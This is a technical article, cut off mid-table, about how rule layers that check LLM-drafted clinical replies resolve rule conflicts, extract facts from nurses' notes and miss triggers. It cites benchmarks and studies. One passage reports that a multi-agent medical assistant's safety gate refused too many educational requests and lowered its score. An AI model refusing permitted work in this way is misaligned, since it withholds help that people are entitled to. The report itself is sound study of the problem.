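Explicit overrides avoid a global ranking. A rule writer states that one particular rule defeats another, and says nothing about pairs that do not conflict. Defeasible logic, a family of logics for rules with exceptions, makes this precise. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, write r > s when rule r overrules rule s. Apart from conclusions that are already certain, a conclusion q follows when three conditions hold:

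- At least one rule for q applies.
- "Not q" is not already certain.
- Every rule for "not q" either fails to apply or loses to an applicable rule for q.

Several rules can meet the last condition together, each defeating a different opposing rule. Antoniou and colleagues use the platypus as an example. Being a monotreme and having fur are reasons to call it a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are reasons not to. If the monotreme rule defeats the egg rule and the fur rule defeats the bill rule, the platypus counts as a mammal, even though neither rule defeats both opposing rules. In the same way, two reasons for sending a patient to hospital can together prevail over two reasons for keeping the patient at home, if each defeats a different one.

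For the constructed patient, the encoding needs only one relation, head injury > pain. The ibuprofen rule doesn't conflict with any other rule, so the warning is kept, and this is the only one of the four encodings that gives the whole correct answer without extra work. The rule base still needs an entry stating that staying at home and going to hospital exclude each other, because defeasible logic treats only a statement and its negation as conflicting.

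If two conflicting rules fire and nobody has specified which overrides the other, neither conclusion follows. Although this is sensible in logic, it is dangerous in a clinic because a validator that treats "no conclusion" as "no requirement" would let the paracetamol reply through. The validator has to return "escalate" when the conflict is undecided.

Legal drafting depends heavily on exceptions, and the legal field already has a standard format for such overrides, so a team that wants to store its own in a portable form need not invent one. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) covers the exchange of legal rules between systems, and an OASIS schema includes an "Override" element that names the prevailing rule and the rule it overrides. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) connects the format to defeasible logic.

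The remaining encoding ranks verdicts instead of rules. If the order from least to most urgent is pass, revise, block, escalate, the validator takes the most urgent verdict from any fired rule, here "escalate". Despite its name, DMN's Priority policy also ranks outputs and ignores the order of the rows. A pipeline for pharmacists uses a related device, urgency floors, which set a minimum urgency. The final verdict leaves out the ibuprofen warning, but the system can easily send the clinician every fired rule along with the verdict.

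Not every DMN engine supports the Priority policy. Camunda's *decision table hit policy* documentation lists five of the seven hit policies and leaves out Priority and Output order. A team using Camunda's engine could collect all the matching rows and pick the most urgent verdict in its own code.

Splitting the decision also reduces the need for precedence. Svirbely's *Can You Trust an LLM with Clinical Decisions?*, a software vendor's blog post, divides antibiotic prescribing for sinusitis into separate steps for choosing the drug, setting the standard dose, adjusting it and assembling the prescription. A language model calls the finished tables as tools. The demonstration had a single test case, so it provides little evidence about safety, but the division is useful. If one table determines where the constructed patient should be treated and another determines which drugs to avoid, the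 ibuprofen warning no longer conflicts with the referral, and even a First table gives the right answer.

### Adding a fourth rule

Rule sets grow, usually at the hands of somebody who didn't write the original rules. Suppose the constructed patient has a care plan, agreed with a doctor, that rules out hospital admission. The clinic adds a rule for such patients:

```
care plan     IF       takes an anticoagulant
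                       AND fell in the past 7 days
                       AND care plan rules out hospital
              UNLESS   cleared
              THEN     tell the patient that the duty doctor
                       will phone today
              VERDICT  revise
```

This rule should defeat both the head-injury rule and the pain rule. A programmer who simply adds it gets the following results:

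| Encoding | With three rules | After adding the care-plan rule | Any sign of trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match (head injury, ibuprofen, pain) | Hospital, no ibuprofen warning | Unchanged; the new rule sits at the bottom, and the validator never reaches it | No |
| Numeric priority (90, 50, 20) | Hospital, no ibuprofen warning | Unchanged; the new rule gets the default of 50 and loses to 90 | No |
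| Explicit override (head injury > pain) | Hospital and ibuprofen warning | Undecided, because nobody has said which rule prevails | Yes, if the code reports undecided cases |
| Most urgent verdict | Escalate to a clinician, with the referral | Unchanged; "escalate" outranks "revise" | No |

So three of the four encodings fail silently. The clinician who receives the referral may know about the care plan anyway, but the rule meant to flag it has no effect.

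Moving the care-plan rule to the top of the list fixes the first encoding, and giving it a priority of 95 fixes the second. But the programmer has to read the other rules first to know that the change is necessary. Under "most urgent verdict wins", an exception that lowers the urgency can never prevail, so the clinic would have to add the care plan to the head-injury rule as an exclusion.

That encoding would work much better if the fourth rule were instead to call an ambulance for signs of a stroke. Its verdict would be more urgent than the others, so it would prevail without any renumbering. The encoding works for rules that raise the urgency of the response but fails for rules that lower it. This bias toward urgency is reasonable for a safety layer, as long as the people writing the rules know about it.

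Wijngaard's issue report to OMG, *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, describes another silent failure, which occurs when facts arrive in stages. A rule near the top of the table may have no output yet because a fact it needs is missing, so a rule further down prevails temporarily. If the clinic's system reads the patient's message before the coded drug list and the nurse's note, its only fact is that the patient is in pain. The pain rule could then prevail for a minute or two, long enough for a member of staff to click "send".

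DMN's default policy, Unique, protects most strictly against conflicts between rules because it forbids overlapping rows. A tool can reject the care-plan rule until someone narrows the head-injury rule so that the two no longer overlap. But someone then has to rewrite old rules for every new exception, and the rows grow longer with conditions that only prevent overlap. For anything larger than a small table, explicit overrides are probably better, with a clinician deciding the cases they leave unresolved.

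### Which rule prevails and which comes first

A layer that passes several pieces of guidance to a clinician, or to a language model that writes the final answer, must also order them. VerClin, Fan and colleagues' system for adding matching guidelines to a model's context, uses one mechanism to decide whether a guideline applies and another to decide how early it appears.

Each VerClin guideline has strong, moderate and weak triggers, a set of hard exclusions, and a risk label: critical, high, medium or low. A language model derives all of these from the guideline text. Code then evaluates each condition on the patient's case, with four possible truth values:

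| Value | Example for "takes an anticoagulant" |
|---|---|
| Entailed | The current drug list includes apixaban |
| Contradicted | A note states that the patient takes no anticoagulant |
| Both | The list includes apixaban, but a letter states that the patient has stopped it |
| Unknown | The record has nothing on the matter |

"Not" swaps entailed and contradicted and leaves "both" and unknown unchanged. Conditions joined by "and" are contradicted as a whole if any one of them is contradicted. Otherwise, the whole is "both" if any condition is "both", entailed if every condition is entailed, and unknown in all remaining cases. "Or" follows the same rules with entailed and contradicted swapped, so one entailed condition makes the whole entailed. When an unknown condition could change the outcome, a language model examines the evidence and assigns that condition one of the four values, and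 the code runs again.

A guideline matches at the strongest tier that has an entailed trigger. An entailed hard exclusion overrides any trigger, but an unknown exclusion does not, so the head-injury guidance would still match if nobody had recorded whether the patient's head was hit. If the evidence for an exclusion conflicts, the guideline stays unresolved and does not go forward, since only matched guidelines do. This is a questionable choice for urgent advice, because a record that contradicted itself on whether the patient had been scanned would remove the head-injury guidance when it should prompt somebody to check.

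One acceptance from the specialty reviewers is then enough to keep a match, and they kept about nine in ten.

VerClin has no relation by which one guideline overrides another. For the constructed patient, the advice on pain relief, ibuprofen and head injury could all reach the answering model, which would have to reconcile them itself. The only help it gets is the order of presentation, which Fan and colleagues compute as

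d = 1 + priority rank + trigger-strength rank

The priority rank runs from 0 (critical) to 3 (low), and the trigger-strength rank runs from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak). Guidance with a lower d appears earlier and with more emphasis.

| Risk label | Strong trigger | Moderate trigger | Weak trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Low | 4 | 5 | 6 |

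Suppose the head-injury guidance is labeled critical but has a weak trigger, because the note mentions a fall but not a blow to the head. It scores 3. The ibuprofen guidance, with a high label and a strong trigger, scores 2 and comes first. General headache advice, with a medium label and a strong trigger, also scores 3 and ties with the head-injury guidance.

Fan and colleagues write that higher-risk guidance appears earlier "independently of whether its trigger was strong, moderate, or weak", but adding the two ranks does not achieve this, because one step of risk counts as much as one step of trigger strength. Multiplying the priority rank by 3 before adding would fix the order. Critical guidance would then score from 1 to 3 and high-risk guidance from 4 to 6, so no strong trigger could push a lesser risk ahead of a greater one. Whether that is better is a clinical question, because critical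 guidance with only a weak trigger would also appear ahead of all lower-risk guidance.

The benchmark results do not settle the question. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians' chats, VerClin scored 74.38. The same answering model (GPT-5.2) scored 69.89 when it received the five most relevant guideline passages, and 46.92 without guidelines but with more reasoning. Most of the improvement over the model without guidelines therefore came from having the guideline text. On LLMEval-Med, VerClin and retrieval tied overall, with VerClin two cases behind on medical reasoning and two ahead on safety and ethics.

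Fan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed on HealthBench Professional. The score fell by 8.65 points without the model's judgments on unknown conditions, and by 5.68 without the channel that passes on the original guideline sentences. Without the corrections drawn from failures on the target benchmarks, the score fell by 4.76 points to 69.45, slightly below plain retrieval. None of these experiments changed the order of presentation, so the formula's effect on the answers is unknown.

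The results also call for caution because Fan and colleagues ran each system only once. They ran HealthBench Hard with an earlier configuration than the other two benchmarks, because repeating it with the later one would have needed about 36,000 more model judgments. The guidelines came from benchmark material, including the grading rubrics. They report excluding the test cases, but their screening analysis separates guidance written for the case at hand from guidance written for other cases, so some overlap may remain. Nothing checks the final output, so placing guidance well in the context cannot guarantee that the advice reaches the patient.

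### Checking a rule base for conflicts

A program can find most conflicts between rules before they go live, whereas reading the rules one by one will not reveal how they interact. The four rules for the constructed patient depend on five yes-or-no facts (pain, anticoagulant, recent fall, cleared and care plan), which give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A short loop can run the validator on each combination and record which rules fire and which prevail. Eight of the combinations are impossible because they describe a patient cleared after a fall that never happened. A rule base should list such exclusions so that nobody wastes time on them.

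A contradiction is a combination in which two fired rules call for incompatible actions and neither overrides the other. With only "head injury > pain" in place, the loop finds two contradictions, both in patients whose care plan rules out hospital, one with pain and one without. Adding "care plan > head injury" resolves the case without pain. The case with pain remains undecided because nobody has specified whether the care-plan rule overrides the pain rule.

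Overrides do not chain under the definition that Antoniou and colleagues give, so "care plan > head injury" and "head injury > pain" do not imply "care plan > pain". The constructed patient exactly matches the undecided combination, but a team that tested only on patients without pain would have missed it. Adding "care plan > pain" as a third override leaves no combination undecided.

The same loop finds rules that can never prevail. In the First table with the care-plan rule at the bottom, that rule fires in two combinations but prevails in neither, because the head-injury rule also fires in both. The care-plan rule never prevails under numeric priority or "most urgent verdict wins" either. The loop would therefore have revealed all three silent failures before they affected any patient. A rule that never prevails may exist only as a fallback, so it is not always a mistake, but somebody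 should explain it.

Priorities between rules can form a cycle. Suppose a colleague later decides that an ordinary headache does not justify a phone call and adds "pain > care plan". The statement sounds reasonable alone, but now the head-injury rule overrides the pain rule, the care-plan rule overrides the head-injury rule, and the pain rule overrides the care-plan rule. When all three fire, none prevails. Antoniou and colleagues generally assume that such cycles do not occur, so a team that relies on their logic has to make sure there are none. A program can check this without any patient facts by repeatedly crossing out any rule that no remaining rule overrides. If rules remain but none can be crossed out, there is a cycle among them.

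Enumeration works for fairly large rule sets. Lyu and colleagues went through 393,216 combinations for their mental-health rules. For numeric facts, only the cut-offs matter, so a rule set that mentions ages 16 and 65 needs three age bands rather than a separate case for every age. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, and 40 such facts give about a trillion.

OMG defines two rows of a decision table as overlapping only if their entries overlap in every column. A program can therefore find overlaps without listing any patients, by comparing rows in pairs, of which a forty-row table has 780.

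For larger or more complicated rule sets, a solver can search for a bad combination without listing them all. This answer set program asks whether the care-plan rule can ever prevail from the bottom of the First table:

```
{ pain; anticoagulant; fell; cleared; care_plan }.

pain_rule      :- pain.
ibuprofen_rule :- pain, anticoagulant.
injury_rule    :- anticoagulant, fell, not cleared.
plan_rule      :- anticoagulant, fell, not cleared, care_plan.

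plan_prevails  :- plan_rule, not injury_rule,
                  not ibuprofen_rule, not pain_rule.

:- not plan_prevails.
```

The line in braces lets the solver choose any combination of facts, and the last line discards every combination in which the care-plan rule does not prevail. The solver finds no combination left, which proves that the rule is dead. A similar program can look for two conflicting rules that fire together without an override.

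When such a combination exists, the solver returns it as a specific patient who is in pain, takes an anticoagulant, has recently fallen, has not been cleared, and has a care plan that advises against hospital. Clinicians can usually decide what should happen to that patient much more easily than whether to give a rule a 90 or a 95. The team can record their answer as an override, keep the patient as a test case, and rerun the check whenever a rule changes.

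## Extracting the facts that triggers depend on

Checks on a rule base take the patient's facts as given. In a clinic, an extractor has to find those facts in a record that several people wrote for other purposes. For the constructed patient (on apixaban, with a fall two days ago and a new headache), the referral depends on one entry in a nurse's notes. Suppose the nurse wrote it on Monday, the patient's message arrived on Tuesday, and the entry reads:

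```
Pt slipped in bathroom Sun pm, landed on L side, bruised hip.
No dizziness beforehand. Daughter also had a fall last month.
```

A clinician would understand this message immediately, but an extractor has to classify "slipped" as a fall, resolve "Sun" to the date two days before the message, apply "no" only to the dizziness, and attribute the other fall to somebody else.

### Facts that need no language model

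A language model should extract only the facts that code cannot. Code can calculate the patient's age from the date of birth and find apixaban in the coded drug list. The model only has to return the day of the fall, and code should then calculate whether the fall is within the seven-day window.

Work on medical calculators supports this division. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (2025) describes a chatbot in which a model fills in a calculator's inputs and code computes the result. When simulated clinicians asked for calculations in medical shorthand, the chatbot gave a wrong result in 2.4% of queries, compared with 18.0% for a model working alone. The chatbot's errors occurred because the model entered wrong values into the calculator.

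TDM-AID, a system for dosing vancomycin, similarly uses code for the calculations and GPT-4o to interpret them. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, so pharmacists measure its level in the blood and adjust the dose. Two pharmacists scored the system's output on 30 past cases from a Malaysian hospital, according to a summary by Apolitical, a website for public servants. The calculations were correct in every case. The parts that relied on the model varied widely, with median scores of 83% for clinical judgement and 58% for predictions, and the advice on when to take the next blood sample failed in all 30 cases. In 17% of cases, the system recommended a dose above the study's safety threshold, which a one-line check could have caught. The perfect calculation score is weak evidence about extraction, because if a model misread the time of a blood sample, the same formula would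 return a wrong answer without warning.

Lu and colleagues tested language models on lung-cancer staging. A cancer's stage combines the size and local spread of the tumour (T), the lymph nodes affected (N) and any distant spread (M). When a small model assigned the stage itself, it got all three right in 8.1% of the English-language cases. When the model extracted the findings and code applied the staging rules, the figure rose only to 26.9%. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the extracted findings, although mistakes in the code or the reference stages could explain some. In one case they describe, another system missed a cancerous lymph node plainly stated in the record, so it staged the cancer too low.

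### From a sentence to a fact

Extraction starts with a schema, which lists the facts to return, their definitions and their permitted values. The entry for the fall might look like this:

```
fact          fall
definition    the patient fell, slipped, tripped, collapsed
              or was found on the floor
not a fall    a falls-risk score; "falls precautions";
              a relative's fall
value         yes / no / not documented
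also return   who fell
              when, in the note's own words
              head hit: yes / no / not documented
              the exact words relied on
```

Code then selects the text for the model to read. For a seven-day window, sending every note from the period is simpler and safer than using a search tool, which usually ranks passages by similarity to a query and passes on only the top few. A search for falls and anticoagulants could rank a long letter about apixaban above one line about a fall in the bathroom, and the model might never receive that line.

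The prompt should define each variable the model has to extract. *CDR-Agent* (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies 15 published rules for injured patients, such as rules for when to scan the neck. For each rule, the prompt gives the model the clinical note and the name, meaning and type of every variable. The model must return a plain list of values and leave out any variable that the note does not determine. Code then converts the values to their declared types, discards rules that do not apply (such as children's rules for an adult), and runs the rest as Python functions.

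If the model has to quote the exact words that support each value, code can search the note for the quote and reject the value if the quote is not there. This catches invented evidence and gives a reviewer a quote to check. It cannot detect facts the model overlooked, such as a fall recorded in the note.

The next step maps the answer to the codes that the rules use. When a fact has only a few permitted values, a fixed table can do this. Drug names need a longer table because the patient might write a brand name, such as "Eliquis" for apixaban. If a name is not in the table, the system should report it to a person.

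Negation, time and whose history is being described all need care, and recording them in separate fields makes mistakes easier to trace. The model should copy a time such as "Sun pm" as written, and code should convert it to a date, counting from the day the nurse wrote the note. A "who fell" field keeps a daughter's fall separate from the patient's. The model should keep entries about relatives and record whom they describe, because a rule about inherited disease may need a relative's history.

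An event sometimes needs two dates. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clinical time, when something happened, from available time, when the information became accessible. The fall happened on Sunday but was entered in the record on Monday. The rule's window depends on the clinical time, while the available time shows whether a reply sent on Sunday evening could have taken the fall into account.

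For the nurse's entry, a correct extraction would be:

```
fall          yes
who fell      patient
when          "Sun pm" (2 days before the message)
head hit      not documented
words         "slipped in bathroom Sun pm"
```

### Six ways to lose a trigger

Each of these steps can lose the fall:

| How the trigger gets lost | Example for the constructed patient |
|---|---|
| Never retrieved | The system sends doctors' letters to the model but not nurses' notes |
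| Mentioned under another name | The model looks for "fall", but the note has "slipped" |
| Judged irrelevant | The model reads about the slip but leaves it out, because a bruised hip seems unrelated to a headache |
| Wrongly negated | The model applies the "no" in "no dizziness" to the fall as well |
| Out of date | The system extracted the facts on Sunday morning and reuses them on Tuesday |
| Dropped by the parser | The model returns "yes (slipped)", the schema allows only "yes", and the code discards the value |

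*MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a benchmark in which models look up patient data and run medical calculators, includes an example of failed retrieval. In an intensive-care case that needed ten calculators, GPT-5 got two right, skipped four that the instructions had named, and got wrong results from three more. Most of the wrong results occurred because the model queried the database for several calculators at once, missed some values, and treated them as unavailable instead of querying again. This is only one case, but it shows why code should log which notes and tables it searched. Without that log, "not documented" could mean either that the record doesn't mention a fall or that a single search failed.

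Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o list alternative names, such as "wrist puffiness" for wrist swelling, and a clinician checked them. Adding these names to the rule descriptions improved the system's accuracy at choosing exactly the right rules by 4% on real notes. The gain was in choosing rules, but alternative names are just as easy to add to a schema.

A record often contains several results for the same test, so extraction can return an old value. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which classifies errors in medical calculations, counts a value from the wrong time point as an extraction error, alongside wrong values and wrong units. A schema can prevent some timing errors by specifying whether a rule uses the latest result, the highest, or the one closest to an event.

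Parser failures are easy to overlook because studies usually clean them up before reporting results. Ding and colleagues tested 15 models on a benchmark of 240 clinical decision points. Three models never produced output in a form the scoring program accepted, and MedGemma-27B, a medical model, failed at 52 of the 240 points. The main analysis scores those failures as empty answers, which is reasonable in a benchmark. But in a clinic, an empty answer could look like a patient with no fall and no headache, so the parser should raise an error and run the extraction again.

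### Denied, or just not mentioned

Developers usually choose a prompt, a model and a schema once and don't change them. In the preprint *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) tested how much the output depends on these choices. Murin used GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano to extract 17 flags from 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. The flags included acute kidney injury, cognitive impairment and documented fall risk, and each could be "yes", "no" or "not documented". One prompt described the task in prose, another asked for quotations before answers, and a third was a questionnaire. Murin ran each prompt with both models on all the summaries.

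The table shows median agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Three values | "No" and "not documented" merged |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts, smaller model | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Between prompts, larger model | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Between models, same prompt | 0.32–0.43 | 0.68–0.70 |

When the possible values were "yes", "no" and "not documented", the larger model did not make the prompts agree more overall. It raised kappa by 0.421 for cognitive impairment but lowered it by 0.397 for acute kidney injury. In a larger sample of 6,500 summaries, 68.6% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The prompts therefore mostly agreed on whether a finding was present, but often disagreed on whether it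 was recorded as absent or just not mentioned.

This confusion does no harm in the referral rule's trigger, because only a "yes" for the fall makes the rule fire. It can do harm in the exclusion for a head that was not hit. The nurse did not mention the head, so an extractor that returns "no" would cancel the referral.

In one example of this kind of error from Murin, the questionnaire prompt produced "no" for cognitive impairment, while the other two prompts produced "not documented". An automated procedure then rewrote the questionnaire, reducing the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75 on the summaries used for tuning.

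These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and three prompts can all make the same mistake. They therefore don't show whether the quotation-first prompt is more accurate than the others. But the method needs no hand-labelled data, so a clinic could run it on its own notes before launch. The low agreement between models is a good reason to repeat tests when a supplier replaces the model, even if the prompt stays the same.

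Xiang and colleagues' results show how much missing values can matter. In their automated tests, any variable the model left out received a value that did not call for a scan. Under the neck rule, for example, a note that mentions none of five warning signs leads to "Imaging not necessary". Whether to treat a missing value as harmless is a separate decision. The table compares this system with GPT-4o, given the note and all the rules in a single prompt. Sensitivity is the share of true cases for which the system recommended a scan, and specificity is the share of other cases for which it did not.

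| Test notes | System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 synthetic notes, no missing values | CDR-Agent | 98.3% | 68.7% |
| | GPT-4o alone | 81.8% | 70.8% |
| 144 real notes, often with missing values | CDR-Agent | 68.3% | 98.3% |
| | GPT-4o alone | 93.6% | 65.2% |

On real notes, CDR-Agent missed far more cases than the model alone. Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to notes that lacked the necessary information. Such misses are expected when every gap counts as a negative finding. The synthetic and real notes are not strictly comparable, because a true case was a patient with a diagnosed injury in the synthetic notes and a patient who had received the scan in the real ones. GPT-4o inferred from the text of the real notes whether the patient had received the scan. The scores also cover only the cases in which the system had chosen the right rule.

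### Finding a fact without using it

A model can repeat a fact from its input when asked and still fail to use it when making a decision. In the preprint *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in emergency triage, where a nurse assigns each patient a level of urgency from 1 to 5. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations and 50 written by clinicians. Each model assigned a level at five points in each conversation.

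Given the complete record, the models reached a kappa of 0.59 to 0.70 against the reference levels. This version of kappa penalises large errors more than small ones. Agreement was lower during the conversations and generally stopped improving after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, the patient's reason for coming. Deleting those turns changed the scores by 0.02 to 0.21, whereas deleting later ones made almost no difference. Reasoning modes and majority votes over five answers brought minor gains at best. When Srirag and colleagues let the models choose when to decide, the best one scored 0.295 on 50 simulated conversations. Three clinicians scored 0.887 to 0.943 and tended to wait longer.

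The later turns did contain useful information. When Srirag and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from those turns, the two models both identified an average of 3.8 in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. Yet the four open models assigned less probability to the correct level as the conversations continued. The evidence that models find the facts comes partly from different models than the evidence that they fail to use them, but none of the six did much better with more of the conversation.

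An extractor should ask narrow factual questions, and the rules should combine the answers. The constructed patient's chief complaint is a headache, but the message also mentions a slip in the bathroom. A model asked how urgent the message is might focus on the headache and give little weight to the slip. The same model would probably find the slip if asked whether the patient had fallen.

Ding and colleagues found a similar gap in hospital care. Their benchmark, WARD, follows 40 patient histories covering 95 hospital stays, and 20 physicians reviewed the reference answers. At each decision point, a model received the record up to that time and had to identify the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state and propose the next actions. Across the 12 models with usable output, the median F1 score was 48.4% for evidence, 17.7% for the patient's state and 11.8% for actions. Even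 when a model identified a piece of evidence, it failed to make the linked response 74% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

The low scores in this preprint may partly reflect strict scoring. Three physicians completed 50 of the decision points under the same conditions. They scored 13.4 points above the models' average on patient state and 19.2 points above it on actions, so their scores were probably far from perfect too.

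The models also lost evidence they had found earlier, at a median rate of 38.0%. Each model read the growing record afresh at every decision point, without seeing its earlier answers. A rule layer can avoid this by storing facts. Once the extractor has found Sunday's fall, code can keep it on file until the seven days are over. A later note might correct that entry, but the code should not delete it just because a later extraction omits the fall.

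### More reasoning or better facts

Lu and colleagues swapped the parts of their system, MedDEx, one at a time, and their results show how much the form of the facts matters. They do not report what share of the errors came from each part. The scores below measure how closely the final treatment plans agreed with clinicians' plans when the system used a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Patient's facts | Model works out the stage | Code works out the stage |
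|---|---|---|
| Free text | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Structured values | 55.9 | 57.6 |

Structured values raised the score by about 9 points, and moving the staging to code raised it by about 2. Letting the model instead of the rules choose the treatment scenario lowered the full system's score by 3.2 points. Removing the separate model call for staging findings lowered the rule code's agreement with the scenarios in clinicians' plans from 65.3% to 54.5%. For the constructed patient, a similar approach would be to ask about falls and head injuries in a separate call rather than in one long questionnaire.

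Extra reasoning was much less reliable. In the test where models chose a treatment scenario from correct facts, a majority vote over five answers raised exact agreement only from 35.4% to 36.1%. On MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions, a panel of models acting as different specialists scored 69.4% with about 21 model calls per case, compared with 68.8% for a single call and 69.7% for MedDEx, which used two calls.

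Lu and colleagues explain that these methods repeatedly work out logic that the guideline already provides. Voting can remove random errors but not a mistake that the model makes every time, and further discussion cannot recover a fact missing from the text all the models read. Larger models may gain more from reasoning than the small ones in these tests, but they would still need the information in the nurse's note.

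### Recall for each fact

A single accuracy figure is a poor way to judge an extractor, because most patients do not have most risk factors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have recently fallen, and a clinic is choosing between three extractors:

| Extractor | Falls found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% |
| Cautious | 10 of 20 | 0 | 99.0% | 50% |
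| Eager | 19 of 20 | 40 | 95.9% | 95% |

The eager extractor has the lowest accuracy but is easily the best for the referral rule. If it misses a fall, the rule doesn't fire, whereas a false alarm triggers the rule only if the patient also takes an anticoagulant and no exclusion applies. Too many false alarms will still lead clinicians to ignore the warnings. The clinic should therefore set a recall target for each fact and then choose the extractor that meets it with the fewest false alarms.

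Averaging recall over all the facts would hide the problem again. An extractor with 99% recall on each of 16 facts and 50% on falls averages 96%.

Errors also compound when a trigger needs several facts. If a rule needs three extracted facts and the extractor finds each one 90% of the time, the rule fires for only about 73% of the patients it should catch, assuming the errors are independent. Lu and colleagues' staging results fit this pattern. T was correct in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. The product of these rates is 25.1%, close to the 26.9% of cases in which the complete stage was correct. Reading the anticoagulant from the coded drug list therefore helps the referral rule, because the rule then depends on one fewer extracted fact.

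For exclusions, the dangerous error is a false "yes". If the extractor wrongly returns "yes" for "assessed for bleeding since the fall", the rule suppresses the referral even though every part of the trigger is correct. Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, is therefore the measure to monitor for that fact.

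## Why a validator cannot act on a trigger it never receives

An extractor that finds each fact 95% of the time can still miss some falls. Adding more rules on the same facts cannot make up for those misses, however well the team writes the rules.

### The argument

Let x stand for everything about a patient and the draft reply, including things nobody wrote down. E(x) is the set of facts that reaches the validator after retrieval, extraction and parsing. R is the rule code, which turns those facts into a verdict:

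verdict = R(E(x))

If two patients, x₁ and x₂, have identical extracted facts, then E(x₁) = E(x₂), so R(E(x₁)) = R(E(x₂)). This holds for every deterministic rule set R.

Imagine a twin of the constructed patient (on apixaban, with a fall two days ago and a new headache). The twin has the same age, drug, headache and draft reply, but never fell. If the extractor overlooks the nurse's note, the validator receives the same facts for both. The clinic could add forty rules, reorder the priorities or buy a better solver, and each change would alter the verdict for both patients or for neither. (Choosing verdicts at random wouldn't help, since both would face the same odds.)

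*A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes SAFE-AI, a pure example of this design. A language model only extracts items from a patient's chart, and coded rules decide whether a safety event occurred. SAFE-AI correctly handled charts with repeated adrenaline doses during resuscitation, where a model working alone often lost track of the order of events. But the code can add up only the doses the model extracts, so if the model misses one, the total is too low and the code has nothing to compare it with.

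A rule can still treat the whole group of look-alike patients more cautiously. Suppose 1,000 patients have the extracted facts "apixaban, new headache, no fall", and 20 of them did fall. The validator can pass all 1,000 drafts and miss 20 patients, or escalate all 1,000 and trouble clinicians with 980 who didn't fall. Escalating is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

where p is the share who fell, M is the harm of missing one of them and F is the cost of one needless escalation. With p at 2%, M has to be more than 49 times F. For bleeding inside the skull it may well be, but the clinic would pay that price for every such message.

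Broad rules can lower a system's performance. *MDIA* (2026) describes a multi-agent medical assistant whose score on 50 cases fell by 13.8 percentage points when its developers let a safety gate fire on every type of task, because the system refused too many educational requests.

The argument also assumes that E stays fixed. A second program that reads the nurse's note directly gives the validator a new input, which can distinguish the patient from the twin. Fixing a missed trigger therefore requires changing the validator's input.

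### The constructed patient without the fall

With the three rules from earlier (pain, ibuprofen and head injury) and the override "head injury > pain", the missed fall has the following effect:

| | Fall extracted | Fall missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that fire | Pain, ibuprofen, head injury | Pain, ibuprofen |
| Override | Head injury defeats pain | None applies |
| Verdict | Escalate | Revise |
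| Advice | Emergency department today, no ibuprofen | Paracetamol at home, no ibuprofen |

With nothing to override it, the pain rule's advice stands. A missed trigger on the ibuprofen rule would have left out one warning, but a missed trigger on the head-injury rule leaves out the referral and also lets through the home-care advice that the referral should have overridden.

The ibuprofen warning makes this error harder to notice. The reply goes out with a correct warning about the patient's own medication, and staff who see that the rule layer revised the draft have some reason to trust the rest of it.

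A missed trigger can also make the advice too urgent. If the clinic has added the care-plan rule and the extractor misses the care plan, the head-injury rule still applies and the patient goes to hospital against the agreed plan.

Conflict checks on the rule base R cannot find this error. They cover the combination of facts with no fall, and the rules give the right result there for a patient who hasn't fallen. But this patient has fallen and the extractor missed it. A check on R alone doesn't compare the extracted facts with the patient.

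### How many patients a rule misses

Suppose a clinic uses the first version of the referral rule, which needed an anticoagulant, a recent fall and a new headache, and extracts all three facts from free text. Suppose also that 1,000 patients meet all three conditions and have no exclusion. If the extractor finds each fact 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds all three for 0.95³, or 85.7%, of the patients. The rule therefore fires for about 857 patients and fails to fire for about 143. If a tester entered the correct facts by hand, the validator would give the right verdict every time, but that test measures only R. The patients get R(E(x)), which is right for about 85.7% of them.

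For other triggers and recall rates, the number missed would be:

| Facts the trigger needs | Missed per 1,000 at 90% recall | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 271 | 143 | 30 |
| 5 | 410 | 226 | 49 |

To miss only 10 patients in 1,000 with a three-fact trigger, the extractor would need about 99.7% recall on each fact.

Real errors are seldom independent. If the extractor always lost the three facts together, for instance because they were all in one note it did not process, the rule would miss only 50 patients. If it never lost two facts for the same patient, the rule would miss 150. So for this trigger, dependence between the errors can greatly reduce the number of missed patients but can hardly increase it.

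Dependence between the extractor and the draft matters far more. A silent rule does no harm if the draft already sends the patient to hospital, so the number of unsafe drafts that get through is

patients × share missed × share of those drafts that are unsafe

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts (10%) are unsafe. If they are spread evenly, about 14 of them are for the 143 missed patients. But unsafe drafts may be more common where extraction fails. If 60% of the drafts for missed patients are unsafe, those patients account for about 86 of the 100 unsafe drafts, and the other patients account for only 14.

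| Unsafe drafts | The layer stops | Get through |
|---|---|---|
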